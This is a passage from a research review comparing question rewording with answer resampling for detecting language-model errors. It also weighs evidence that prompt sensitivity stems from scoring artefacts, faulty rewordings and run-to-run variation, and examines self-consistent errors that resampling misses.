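Yang and colleagues tested four styles of rewriting a question, from swapping in synonyms to adding detail. They used Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama 2, with questions from three multiple-choice science datasets. Each model answered ten rewrites of each question, and its most common answer became its final one.

That last step lowers accuracy. With greedy decoding, Mistral-7B answered 74% of the harder ARC questions correctly in their original form, but only 60% by majority vote over expanded versions. One of the published rewrites shows how this can happen. The original question is which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food, and the answer is saliva. The expanded version includes the phrase "enzyme secretion", and two of the wrong options begin with the word "Enzymes".

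Bad rewrites can also make the detector look better than it is. When a rewrite confuses a model, its answers tend to scatter, which makes its errors easy to detect, and these added errors can raise AUROC. The Brier score guards against this because it penalises wrong answers as well as misplaced confidence. It is the squared distance between the probabilities given to the options and the correct answer, and lower is better.

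The most useful results compare random sampling alone with random sampling plus rewording. These are averages over the three datasets for the style that Yang and colleagues call "rephrase":

| Model | AUROC | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.644 → 0.851 | 75% → 67% | 0.467 → 0.434 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.650 → 0.717 | 49% → 44% | 0.716 → 0.781 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.779 → 0.755 | 48% → 40% | 0.638 → 0.712 |

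The other styles follow much the same pattern. Accuracy fell in all 36 comparisons across four styles, three models and three datasets. AUROC rose in all 24 comparisons with the two 7-billion-parameter models and fell in all 12 with the larger one. The Brier score improved in only 6 of the 36. Yang and colleagues conclude that rewording works best with greedy decoding, which otherwise gives a single answer with no measure of confidence.

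A user can avoid the loss of accuracy by keeping the original answer and using the rewordings only to decide whether to trust it. Bad rewordings then cause false alarms instead of wrong answers. SAC3 and SPUQ both work this way.

### The same number of answers

If rewording exposes errors that resampling misses, it should separate right from wrong answers better when both methods get the same number of answers from the model. Zhang and colleagues tested this with ten answers per method. They applied the same scoring rule to both, which makes theirs the cleanest comparison available from these studies. They took 250 questions from each of two datasets, collected answers from GPT-3.5 and checked them by hand. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, resampling had an AUROC of 0.742 and rewording 0.813. On Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, the figures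 were 0.705 and 0.772. Rewording also scored higher on both datasets with GPT-4 and PaLM 2, by 5 to 8 points.

Newer models have given a less favourable result. In their 2026 comparison, Wang and Zhang implemented SPUQ with the original question and four rewordings, and gave the resampling methods five samples of the original. Averaging their AUROC figures over four models gives:

| Dataset | Semantic entropy (resampling) | SelfCheckGPT (resampling) | SPUQ (rewording) |
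|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.768 | 0.782 | 0.803 |
| HotpotQA | 0.782 | 0.803 | 0.796 |
| CoQA | 0.733 | 0.763 | 0.728 |
| All three | 0.761 | 0.783 | 0.776 |

Rewording scores higher than one resampling method and lower than the other. The methods also differ in how they compare answers, which seems to matter more than whether the answers come from rewording or resampling. Wang and Zhang scored the same five samples with nine resampling formulas, and the averages ranged from 0.761 to 0.783. SPUQ, which rewords the question, averaged 0.776. The closest match to SPUQ is a resampling method that also measures the similarity of answers with text embeddings (numerical representations of meaning). It averaged 0.765, which would put the benefit of rewording at about 0.01. A second rewording method, Inverse-Entropy, had the lowest average of all eleven sampling methods, at 0.756.

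Rewording had mixed results across the datasets. It did best on TriviaQA, where the model answers from memory, and worst on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage during a conversation. A follow-up question such as "And where did she go?" is hard to reword without changing what it refers to. That could explain the gap, though Wang and Zhang didn't test it.

The best method on these open questions, SteerConf, varies the prompt by asking the question under several instructions that call for more or less caution. It then combines the model's stated confidence with the stability of both its confidence and its answers. Its average AUROC was 0.826, but repeating an unchanged request for candidate answers with probabilities reached 0.825, so varying the prompt was evidently not necessary for that level of performance.

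Methods that generate the same number of answers can require different amounts of computation. SPUQ needs one extra call to write its paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues also check each rewording, and Bao and colleagues use a separate rewriting prompt for each of their seven variants and then check each result. On long reasoning problems, this may add relatively little computation because the answers are much longer than the rewordings. Bao and colleagues allowed up to 8,192 tokens for an answer to a mathematics problem and 1,024 for a rewrite. For short factual questions, writing and checking the rewordings could take more computation than answering the questions.

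### Predicting difficulty instead of error

The comparison by Bao and colleagues seems at first to favour rewording. They gave each model seven rewordings of a mathematics problem, answered at temperature zero, and seven samples of the original at temperature 0.7. They then measured how well each signal tracked the problem's difficulty, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The averages over four models per dataset were:

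| Signal | E2H-AMC | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among seven rewordings | 0.557 | 0.532 |
| Semantic entropy of seven samples | 0.508 | 0.509 |
| Length of one solution (eight models) | 0.489 | 0.573 |

Rewording did better in six of the eight pairings of model and dataset. However, difficulty here means the share of other models that got the problem wrong, so it doesn't count the model's own mistakes.

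A measure that tracks difficulty well can still be poor at detecting errors. When Bao and colleagues looked only at problems that a model had answered correctly, disagreement among rewordings still had an average correlation of 0.486 with difficulty, against 0.437 for semantic entropy. So rewording a hard problem tends to change the model's answer even when the original answer was right. This is useful for estimating the difficulty of a new test, but it can raise false alarms for someone deciding whether to trust an answer.

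The scoring may also favour rewording, because it counts unreadable answers as disagreement for rewordings but not for semantic entropy. If hard problems produce more unreadable answers, the correlation rises for rewording alone. The rewordings include a table layout and a Chinese translation, so the result covers more than changes of phrasing. The length of a single solution, which requires no extra runs, did about as well as either method.

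Bao and colleagues tested a practical use, sending some of a weak model's problems to GPT-5.5. They chose problems with middling agreement, because a stronger model often fails on the hardest ones too and has nothing to fix on the easiest. The variants kept the question unchanged and altered only the instruction around it, for example by asking the model to check its reasoning. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy was about 0.3 percentage points higher than with random selection, which is less than one problem in the test set of 280. With Phi-4, the gain over the best alternative was 0.7 points when the target was to send 10% of problems and 4.4 points when it was 20%. They didn't test selection by resampling, so the experiment doesn't show which method is better at choosing problems to send.

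### Varied instructions in programming

Code offers a different kind of check, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) gave three small models short Python tasks under several system messages that worded the same request differently. For each task, the models wrote one program per message at temperature 0.9. The researchers computed each program's mean token entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability at each token. They then trained a simple statistical model to predict failure from the average of these values and their variance across messages.

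The table gives each signal's correlation with passing the tests. A useful signal should have a strongly negative correlation, since high uncertainty ought to go with failure.

| Model | One prompt | Several system messages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.416 | −0.631 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | −0.234 | −0.476 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | −0.216 | 0.021 |

Varying the system message helped considerably on two models but eliminated the signal on the third. The two columns differ in more than wording, though, because the second uses several calls instead of one and also benefits from training on examples with known results. To isolate the effect of wording, Rakasi and colleagues would have had to repeat a single system message the same number of times and train on those results too. The method also doesn't check whether the programs do the same thing, so it could miss cases where each message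 leads confidently to a different program, which are the cases that make rewording attractive.

Correlations of this size may be too weak to act on. Rakasi and colleagues used another signal, with correlations between −0.196 and −0.475, to decide when a model should discard its program and write a new one. Accuracy fell in five of six trials because the model often replaced working programs with broken ones.

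### Mistakes that resampling repeats

An average over all errors can hide a large benefit on a few. Resampling already finds the many wrong answers that vary from run to run. Rewording the question would be worthwhile if it caught self-consistent errors, which a model repeats every time.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing this directly. They took two sets of 500 questions from earlier research. One set asks whether a given number is prime, and the other asks whether any US senator from a certain state had attended a certain college. They paired every question with a wrong answer and measured how often each method rejected it, using ten answers from GPT-3.5 and a threshold of 0.5:

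| Questions | Ten resamples | Ten rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 48.2% | 93.2% |
| Senators | 29.6% | 97.0% |

By subtraction, at least 45% of the wrong answers about primes and at least 67% of those about senators were caught by rewording but missed by resampling. Rewording also caught more of GPT-4's errors than resampling did, 91% against 38% on the prime questions and 62% against 18% on the senator questions.

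These gains are far larger than any of the averages above, but the design of the test inflates them. Every number in the prime set is prime, and the correct answer to every senator question is "No". A model that said "Yes" to any reworded question about primes would reject every wrong answer in that set without doing any arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues also ran a balanced version, in which half the questions came with the right answer, and rewording had an AUROC above 0.99 on both sets. The problem remains, because the correct answer is still the same throughout each set. Adding numbers that aren't prime would have shown whether rewording made the model more accurate or only changed which answer it favoured.

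The result shows that a model can keep giving a wrong answer to one wording of a question when other wordings would change that answer. It doesn't show how often this happens on ordinary questions. The gains of about 7 points on HotpotQA and Natural Questions are a better guide, since the answers in those datasets vary, but those figures reflect both errors the model makes consistently and errors it makes only some of the time.

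A cleaner test would start from questions on which every resample agrees, and count how often rewording changes the wrong answers and how often it changes the right ones. Both rates matter, because answers that a model repeats every time are usually correct. Suppose 100 such answers include 10 wrong ones, and rewording changes half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones. The user would get 14 warnings, five for errors that resampling would have missed and nine that are false alarms.

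## Is prompt sensitivity an artefact of scoring?

Prompt sensitivity became a standard worry in 2023 and 2024. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Melanie Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spaces and separators. These changes moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, according to *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). In *State of What Art?* (2024), Moran Mizrahi and colleagues tested many paraphrases of the instructions in existing benchmarks, covering 6.5 million test instances. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues, 2026) reports that paraphrasing could dramatically change both scores and model rankings.

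These results concern a model's average score on a whole test. Someone who rewords a question to check an answer relies on changes in that single answer, which can be quite different from changes in the average. Both kinds of evidence depend on a program reading the replies correctly, and some researchers think misread replies explain most of the reported sensitivity.

### Replies that the program misreads

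*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that prompt sensitivity is an artefact of scoring. The researchers tested four small open models and three commercial ones on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. GPT-4o generated the templates, which changed the instruction, the option labels or the requested answer format but not the question itself. For example, one template specifies the format "I have chosen option [choice]", and another numbers the options instead of lettering them. The models answered with greedy decoding, and the researchers scored the answers in two ways.

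The first scoring method was the automatic rule that researchers commonly use for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, this rule takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the prompt, without reading a written answer. This can fail when a template asks for a full sentence, because the natural continuation is then the start of that sentence and every option on its own is unlikely. On a reading comprehension test, the rule counts the words an answer shares with the key, so "Fifty years" gets half marks when the key is "50 years". The second method was to let the model reply freely and have an LLM judge compare the reply with the correct answer.

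The scoring method greatly affected the results. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the automatic rule, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Random guessing gets about 25% on questions with four options. Under the judge, the average accuracy was 90% and the standard deviation was 0.005. Since the model answered about 90% of the questions correctly under every template, the low scores under the automatic rule must come from the measurement.

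Model rankings also became more consistent across templates. Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and computed the rank correlation between every pair of templates. With four models, swapping two that are adjacent in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8.

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Automatic rule | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
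| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The last row shows that stable rankings don't require a judge. The rule for MATH, a set of competition problems, simplifies expressions and tests whether two are mathematically equal. It therefore recognises equivalent answers, and its rankings are as stable as the judge's. Hua and colleagues also swapped their judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, for GPT-4o-mini on ARC-Challenge and got nearly the same results. They then tested two older models to check whether prompt sensitivity had disappeared only in newer ones. For Llama-2-7B, scoring with the judge cut the standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.02 and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%, so the automatic rule had been missing many correct answers.

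This is convincing evidence about average scores on multiple-choice tests, and it casts doubt on any report of large swings that relied on option probabilities. But on GPQA, the order of the four open models still changed a good deal when the judge scored the answers. The correlation there rises to 0.90 when the ranking includes the three commercial models, but that may only be because the commercial models are clearly better and rarely trade places with the others. The study also has little bearing on rewording as a check, since none of its multiple-choice templates reworded the question.

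### Steady averages, changing answers

The best evidence against reading Hua and colleagues' result too broadly comes from replies that three students marked by hand. For each benchmark, the students marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Overall, the model was right under every template or wrong under every template on 73% of the questions. The share was 88% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, 86% on ARC-Challenge and only 52% on GPQA.

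The researchers take these figures as further support, and requiring 12 results to match is a strict test. Even so, when people marked the answers, whether the model was right depended on the template for more than a quarter of the questions. Average accuracy can stay steady despite this, because the questions a model gets wrong when the template changes are offset by others it now gets right. Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of half a percentage point across templates, yet 7 of the 50 sampled questions changed between right and wrong.

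The 73% also overstates how stable the answers were, because a question counts as stable even if the model gave 12 different wrong answers to it. This matters most on SimpleQA, where the model was GPT-4.1-mini. That model got only 16% of SimpleQA questions right in the study by Faghih and colleagues, so it probably got many of the stable questions wrong every time.

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on reworded questions from two factual sets, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two mathematics sets, GSM8K and MATH-500. Each question had several rewordings, about eight on GSM8K, and the models answered with greedy decoding. For the factual questions, four language models marked every answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a mark counted only if at least three agreed. For the mathematics problems, a program treated equal numbers, such as 0.25 and 1/4, as the same answer. Rigid text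 matching therefore can't explain their results.

They compared the result on the original wording with the most common result across all versions of the question. The table gives the figures for GPT-4.1, with the last two columns calculated from the published percentages. "Lost" means the result on the original wording was right but the most common result was not, and "gained" means the reverse.

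| Test | Questions | Right on original | Right by majority | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 1,040 | 38.3% | 38.4% | 45 | 46 |
| TruthfulQA | 405 | 76.3% | 75.1% | 18 | 13 |
| GSM8K | 970 | 94.0% | 93.6% | 17 | 13 |
| MATH-500 | 143 | 94.4% | 90.9% | 6 | 1 |

GPT-4.1's results on 91 SimpleQA questions changed with the wording, but its overall score changed by only one question. Faghih and colleagues call this kind of stability a by-product of offsetting errors. Someone who compared only the two accuracies would conclude that the wording made no difference.

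For error detection, which answers change matters as much as how many do. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 got 58 questions wrong at first, and the rewordings corrected 22% of them while overturning only 2% of the right answers. A changed result on GSM8K is therefore a good sign that something was wrong. On SimpleQA, the rewordings overturned 11% of the right answers and corrected 7% of the rest. These rates understate how often rewording exposes an error, because they leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would also alert a user.

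Weaker models' results changed more. GPT-3.5 lost 42% of the SimpleQA answers it had originally got right. But it had got only 9% right, and with accuracy that low, some of the correct answers are lucky guesses that wouldn't be repeated on any second attempt. Reasoning at length before answering made results more consistent on some tests but not on others. With Qwen3-8B, the share of questions whose result differed from the majority fell from 15.7% to 8.0% on TruthfulQA but rose from 16.3% to 20.2% on SimpleQA.

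Faghih and colleagues report mismatch rates of up to 23%, but not every mismatch involves a correct answer. One of the highest rates comes from Qwen3-1.7B on TruthfulQA, where accuracy was exactly the same before and after. Of the 385 questions, 89 changed label. Only 44 of these moved into or out of "correct", 22 in each direction. The other 45 moved between "incorrect" and "not attempted". A model that declines to answer one version of a question and answers another wrongly is inconsistent, but the user hasn't lost a right answer.

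Faghih and colleagues go further and argue that a model that answers any version of a question correctly has the knowledge but fails to retrieve it. GPT-4.1 answered 76% of TruthfulQA questions correctly in their original wording, 86% in at least one version and 59% in every version. The 86% is a generous estimate of the model's knowledge, because each added version is another attempt and can raise the figure but never lower it. They also had models write their own paraphrases before answering, and six of seven models then got more SimpleQA questions right. Most of these models also got more wrong. GPT-3.5 rose from 9% to 12% correct and from 40% to 68% incorrect, because it declined far fewer questions. That looks more like more guessing than recovered knowledge.

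Changes of this kind matter in medicine, where hospitals and vendors use the same model with different prompts. Kolbeinsson and colleagues had models read patient records and choose from a fixed set of labels, such as six categories for the type of multiple sclerosis. For each record, they measured the share of paraphrased prompts that gave a different label from the base prompt. More accurate models weren't necessarily more stable. When they searched for prompts that scored well on both accuracy and stability, the labels changed less often, though accuracy sometimes fell slightly.

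### What costs the strongest models points

Average accuracy can still change when the wording of the prompt gets worse. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the prompts of six multiple-choice tests and measured how much accuracy fell. The models tested included two commercial ones from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, with GPT-5's reasoning set to a minimum. The table gives the drop in percentage points under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the six tests.

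| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged words: typos, missing small words, extra spaces, split or merged words | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Padding: quotation marks, spaces or blank lines at both ends | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Additions: a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrases written by GPT-4o | 0.4 | 5.7 |

Under the default setting for typos, each word had a 50% chance of being a target. Claude's score fell from 78.6% to 74.4%, arguably a small drop for such heavy damage to the text. Its worst result came from runs of extra spaces scattered through the text, which a person would hardly notice. Small open models could be far more fragile. Adding five quotation marks to each end of the prompt lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 78.5% to 62.0%.

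Paraphrasing, the change that matters most here, affected the two commercial models differently. Claude's average barely moved under any of three styles of paraphrase, while GPT-5 lost between 4.6 and 5.7 points under each. The GPT-5 figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 12.4, because the loss varied greatly between tests. GPT-5 also lost 4.0 points with a persona, 4.1 with an emotional phrase, and 3.7 with spaces around punctuation. Since such different edits caused similar losses, the losses may share a cause that has little to do with meaning.

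Misread replies may explain some of the loss. In this study, a program accepted an answer only if the model had put its letter inside a special tag, so a correct reply in the wrong format scored nothing. Hua and colleagues warn about this kind of rule. A separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5 left out every question on which the program failed to find an answer. In that analysis, three kinds of word damage together lowered the score by 2.8 points, whereas the same three lowered it by between 4.3 and 6.5 points in the main results. The two analyses seem to weight the six tests differently, so the comparison is only weak evidence that formatting failures account for part of the loss. Romanou and colleagues could test this by having a judge read the replies that contained no tag.

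Claude's small average loss under paraphrasing doesn't show that its results on single questions are stable, and GPT-4.1's results on SimpleQA illustrate why. Romanou and colleagues measure changes within questions as a share of all the variation in a model's results. Counting every kind of change together, this share was more than a quarter for the two commercial models and around half for most of the open ones. They ran each version only once, so the share also includes any variation that repeating the same prompt would have produced, and they describe it as an upper bound on the effect of the prompt.

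### Agents that fail on a second try

Tests of agents usually check whether the agent did the job, such as issuing the right refund, so the phrasing of a reply matters less and errors in the answer key become the bigger scoring risk. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the other 26.

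Each agent attempted every task five times in its original form and also attempted five rewordings written by GPT-4o. The temperature was zero wherever the provider allowed it. Even so, outcome consistency was low for all the models, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Most agents coped well when tools were made to time out or return errors, but robustness to rewording varied widely between models, with modest improvements in the latest ones.

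The faulty τ-bench tasks allow a direct test of whether bad scoring creates apparent unreliability. The researchers compared results on the full set with results on the sound tasks alone. All the agents were more accurate on the sound tasks, and their confidence matched their results more closely. An agent that confidently does the right thing looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong, which would explain the closer match. Consistency and robustness showed no dependable improvement, so most of the unreliability between runs remained after the faulty tasks were removed.

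The robustness score compares two average accuracies, so 91 changes like those of GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, where losses and gains cancel, would leave it at a perfect 1. The models that look robust in this study may therefore have stable answers or changes that cancel. A low score is easier to interpret, because it means the agent lost more tasks than it gained after rewording.

### Ambiguous questions

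Even with perfect scoring, two different answers can both be reasonable. "When did the team win the championship?" has many correct answers if nobody has mentioned a team. A model that gives one year for one wording and another year for the next may be choosing between valid readings, but a checking program would still count the change as a failure.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, try to detect ambiguous questions. The usual method is to ask a language model to paraphrase the question and then compare the answers. They argue that this can fail because the model has to interpret an ambiguous question to paraphrase it, and the new version tends to contain only the interpretation it chose. The answers then agree because the paraphrase has removed the ambiguity.

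Their alternative makes small edits by fixed rules that ignore the meaning. A program swaps a word for a common synonym, turns "Who's" into "Who is", replaces "When" with "At what time" or puts a phrase such as "Hey so" at the front. The method then collects five answers to the original question and one to each edited version, and measures how much the pooled answers disagree. A second version uses the model's internal signals to decide which words to edit.

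The results are modest. AUROC here measures how well a score separates ambiguous questions from clear ones. Averaged over two sets of text questions and two sets of questions about images, the rule-based method's AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.64 for each of three model families, against 0.53 to 0.58 for semantic entropy. On one of the text sets, the rule-based method was close to chance with two of the three models.

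On the text questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance, so repeated answers to ambiguous questions were hardly more scattered than repeated answers to clear ones. If ambiguity caused much of the disagreement between runs, the AUROC should have been clearly above chance. These models often seem to adopt the same reading each time, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement between repeats, at least for the three open models tested. It could still explain why answers change between wordings, because a paraphrase can change which reading a model adopts.

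### Rewordings that change the meaning

Rewordings that change the correct answer are a more serious problem for the studies above, because a model that answers the new question correctly gets marked wrong.

Faghih and colleagues checked their rewordings more carefully than most. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, and a program discarded any that shared at least 80% of their words with the original. The same model then judged whether the two versions asked for exactly the same information, and a separate classifier checked that each version entailed the other. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed with the program in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

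Those are good figures for a single pair, but each question has several rewordings. On GSM8K, agreement was 92.4% and the average question had 8.4 rewordings. If the other 7.6% are all faulty and occur independently, the chance that a question has at least one faulty version is

1 − 0.924^8.4 ≈ 49%

One bad version in eight can leave the majority result unchanged, but it is much more likely to affect any measure that requires every version to agree, such as the share of questions a model gets right in all versions.

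The accuracy figures offer some evidence that faulty rewordings contribute to the measured sensitivity. Averaged over all versions of the GSM8K questions, accuracy fell by between 3 and 6.5 points for each of the 13 models, with little difference between strong and weak ones. GPT-4.1 lost 4.3 points and Llama-3-8B lost 6.4, although GPT-4.1 is far better at these problems. Sensitivity to wording ought to shrink as models improve, whereas faulty rewordings would lower every model's accuracy by a similar amount, since skill doesn't help when the answer key is wrong. If 7.6% of the versions were faulty, that alone could account for the loss. Faghih and colleagues, however, argue that their checks rule out faulty rewordings as the cause of the inconsistencies they found.

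As part of their evidence, they repeated the GSM8K analysis with a stricter filter, which kept a rewording only if GPT-5 also accepted it. This raised agreement with people to about 97.7%. The table gives the share of questions on which the original result differed from the majority.

| Model | First filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.7% | 1.4% |
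| GPT-4o | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.7% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 17.7% | 18.8% |

They conclude that the filter does not change the overall pattern. That holds for the weaker models, but for the three commercial models in the table, the rate fell by about a quarter to a half. This suggests that bad rewordings caused a good part of these models' apparent sensitivity on GSM8K, though the stricter filter also left slightly fewer versions per question, which may have had some effect. As models improve, genuine failures become rarer, so a fixed number of bad test items accounts for a larger share of the remaining failures.

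Brittlebench has a similar weak point in its programming tests. A language model judged 2,400 altered multiple-choice questions and found that only five had lost information needed for the answer. One cause was the splitting of a phrase such as "greater than". But when the researchers damaged words in programming tasks, the accuracy of Qwen-32B fell from 37% to under 1%. The model had copied the split words into its code, producing lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which cannot run. Romanou and colleagues count this as brittleness, but it's at least debatable whether a task still has the same correct answer after the test has broken the names that the code depends on.

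### A baseline of plain repeats

None of the studies so far shows how many of the changes would have happened if the wording had stayed the same. Hua and colleagues and Faghih and colleagues used greedy decoding and treated it as deterministic. But commercial models can give different replies to the same prompt at temperature zero, so some of GPT-4.1's 91 changes on SimpleQA might have appeared if the researchers had repeated the original question.

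*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, makes a rare direct comparison between reordering the options and repeating the same prompt. Three commercial models answered MMLU questions with the options in four different orders, then answered the first order again. For two of the models, reordering changed the answer about as often as repetition did. For the third, reordering changed it somewhat more often. Much of an apparent effect of option order can therefore be ordinary variation between runs, but this comparison doesn't show whether the same is true of rewording.

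The comparison has to use the same number of runs on each side. Suppose a model gives its usual answer 97% of the time and one other answer 3% of the time, whatever the order of the options. Two runs will differ about 6% of the time, and four runs will include both answers about 11% of the time. A researcher who compared four runs in different orders with two runs in the same order would see the rate nearly double and might blame the order, which has no effect in this example. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* avoids this by comparing pairs of runs in both cases.

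*Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) builds the correction into its main measure. It studies a system that looks up documents before answering, and it varies the size of the document collection. The measure compares agreement between repeats with the same collection to agreement between runs with different collections, and counts only the difference. The same calculation works for wording:

excess disagreement = disagreement between wordings − disagreement between repeats of one wording

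A model might always answer one question correctly in wording A and always give the same wrong answer in wording B. On a second question, it might give the right answer half the time and the same wrong answer the other half, in both wordings. Average accuracy is 50% on both questions, and a test with one run per wording can show a change on either. Running each wording several times separates the two cases, with disagreement measured as the share of answer pairs that differ in meaning. The first question has a disagreement of 1 between wordings and 0 within them, so the excess between wordings is 1. The second has 0.5 both between and within wordings, so the excess is 0. A user learns more from rewording than from resampling only on the first question.

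Measuring this excess would settle most of the dispute, provided that people checked every rewording and a reliable judge compared the answers. If the automatic rule is misreading replies, both kinds of disagreement should shrink towards zero once the judge replaces it. If the cause is chance variation, both should remain and be about equal. An excess that remains after these checks would mean that the wording itself changes the answers. Researchers would also need to report the excess separately for questions that the model first got right and those it first got wrong.

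On present evidence, the sceptics are right that many of the large swings in average scores on multiple-choice tests are artefacts of scoring. They haven't shown that individual answers are stable, and their own hand-marked sample suggests they are not. We don't yet know how much of that instability comes from wording in the strongest models, though the stricter filter on GSM8K suggests that wording may contribute little on easy mathematics. Rabanser and colleagues may already have the data to find out for agents, because they ran five repeats and five rewordings of every task. They would need to compare the outcomes task by task instead of dividing one average by another.

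## When every variant gives the same wrong answer

In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants wrote their own prompts for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models and drew 50 samples per question. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports that on two questions from the science test GPQA, everyone who ran them got C, though the listed answer is B. Repeating a question doesn't expose such a mistake, and here different prompts didn't either. These cases support the view that a model's agreement with itself is weak evidence of truth, and that a tester needs a second model.

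Consistent wrong answers are not rare in Ding's data. At least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of its GPQA results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those, or 37% of all results. The majority answer was wrong in 52% of all results, so about seven in ten of the model's wrong answers came with high agreement. That share was under half for GPT-4.1-mini, which was slightly more accurate on the same questions. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a medical case study. More self-consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had validated, even after controlling for benchmark scores.

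Several features of Ding's test make high-agreement errors more likely. GPQA questions have only four options, and a few of the answers marked correct may be wrong. GPT-4.1 also wasn't asked to reason step by step. Asking GPT-4.1-mini to do so cut the error rate of its high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%. On competition mathematics, where answers are integers from 0 to 999, GPT-4.1 got only 17% right, but its average agreement was 46%, low enough to give a user some warning.

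Some of the agreement on GPQA comes from the order of the answer options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 kept the same answer across orders on only 56% of them, and GPT-4.1-mini on 35%. Reordering can therefore expose some errors that persist under resampling, but it also changes right answers, and GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%.

### Counting self-consistent errors

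Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these mistakes self-consistent errors and give a definition that a program can apply:

1. The model answers a question with greedy decoding, and an LLM judge compares the answer with the key.
2. If the answer is wrong, the model answers 15 more times at temperature 0.5.
3. A classifier checks whether all 16 answers mean the same. If they do, the error is self-consistent. If even one differs, it is inconsistent.

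Nine Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, answered questions from TriviaQA and the science set SciQ. Inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Larger models therefore made fewer mistakes, but resampling would miss a larger share of them.

The number of errors that count as self-consistent depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 90% of the time at temperature 1 and one other answer 10% of the time. If each answer is a single token, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the wrong answer's share to 98.8%. The chance that 15 samples all repeat it is then 83%, compared with 21% at temperature 1. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues count as self-consistent would probably become inconsistent at the higher temperature that Farquhar and colleagues used for semantic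 entropy.

### How much of the failure is built in

Tan and colleagues then tested several detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They built one test set with only self-consistent errors and another with only inconsistent ones. The two sets matched in number of errors and in number of right answers. The table averages their AUROC figures over the four models and two datasets.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
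|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.81 | 0.91 |

A probe is a small network trained to predict errors from the model's internal states, the numbers it computes while processing text. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, semantic entropy scored 0.46 and 0.88, the same as the averages.

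The low score for semantic entropy results almost entirely from how Tan and colleagues selected the errors. If all samples have the same meaning, the entropy is zero, so a self-consistent error can tie with a right answer but never score higher. The AUROC is then half the share of right answers that have zero entropy. If that share is 92%, the AUROC is 0.46. A few individual results slightly exceed 0.5, which is possible if the ten samples used for the entropy differed from the 15 used to select the errors. Selection also inflates the 0.88, because every inconsistent error has at least one sample that disagrees.

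The trend with model size is more informative, because it affects how well semantic entropy works on an ordinary mix of errors. AUROC is an average over pairs of wrong and right answers. If a share s of the errors is self-consistent, and the right answers are the same in both sets, then

overall AUROC = 0.46s + 0.88(1 − s)

This gives 0.84 when a tenth of the errors are self-consistent and 0.67 when half are. If larger models mainly eliminate inconsistent errors, resampling becomes worse at detecting errors as models become more accurate.

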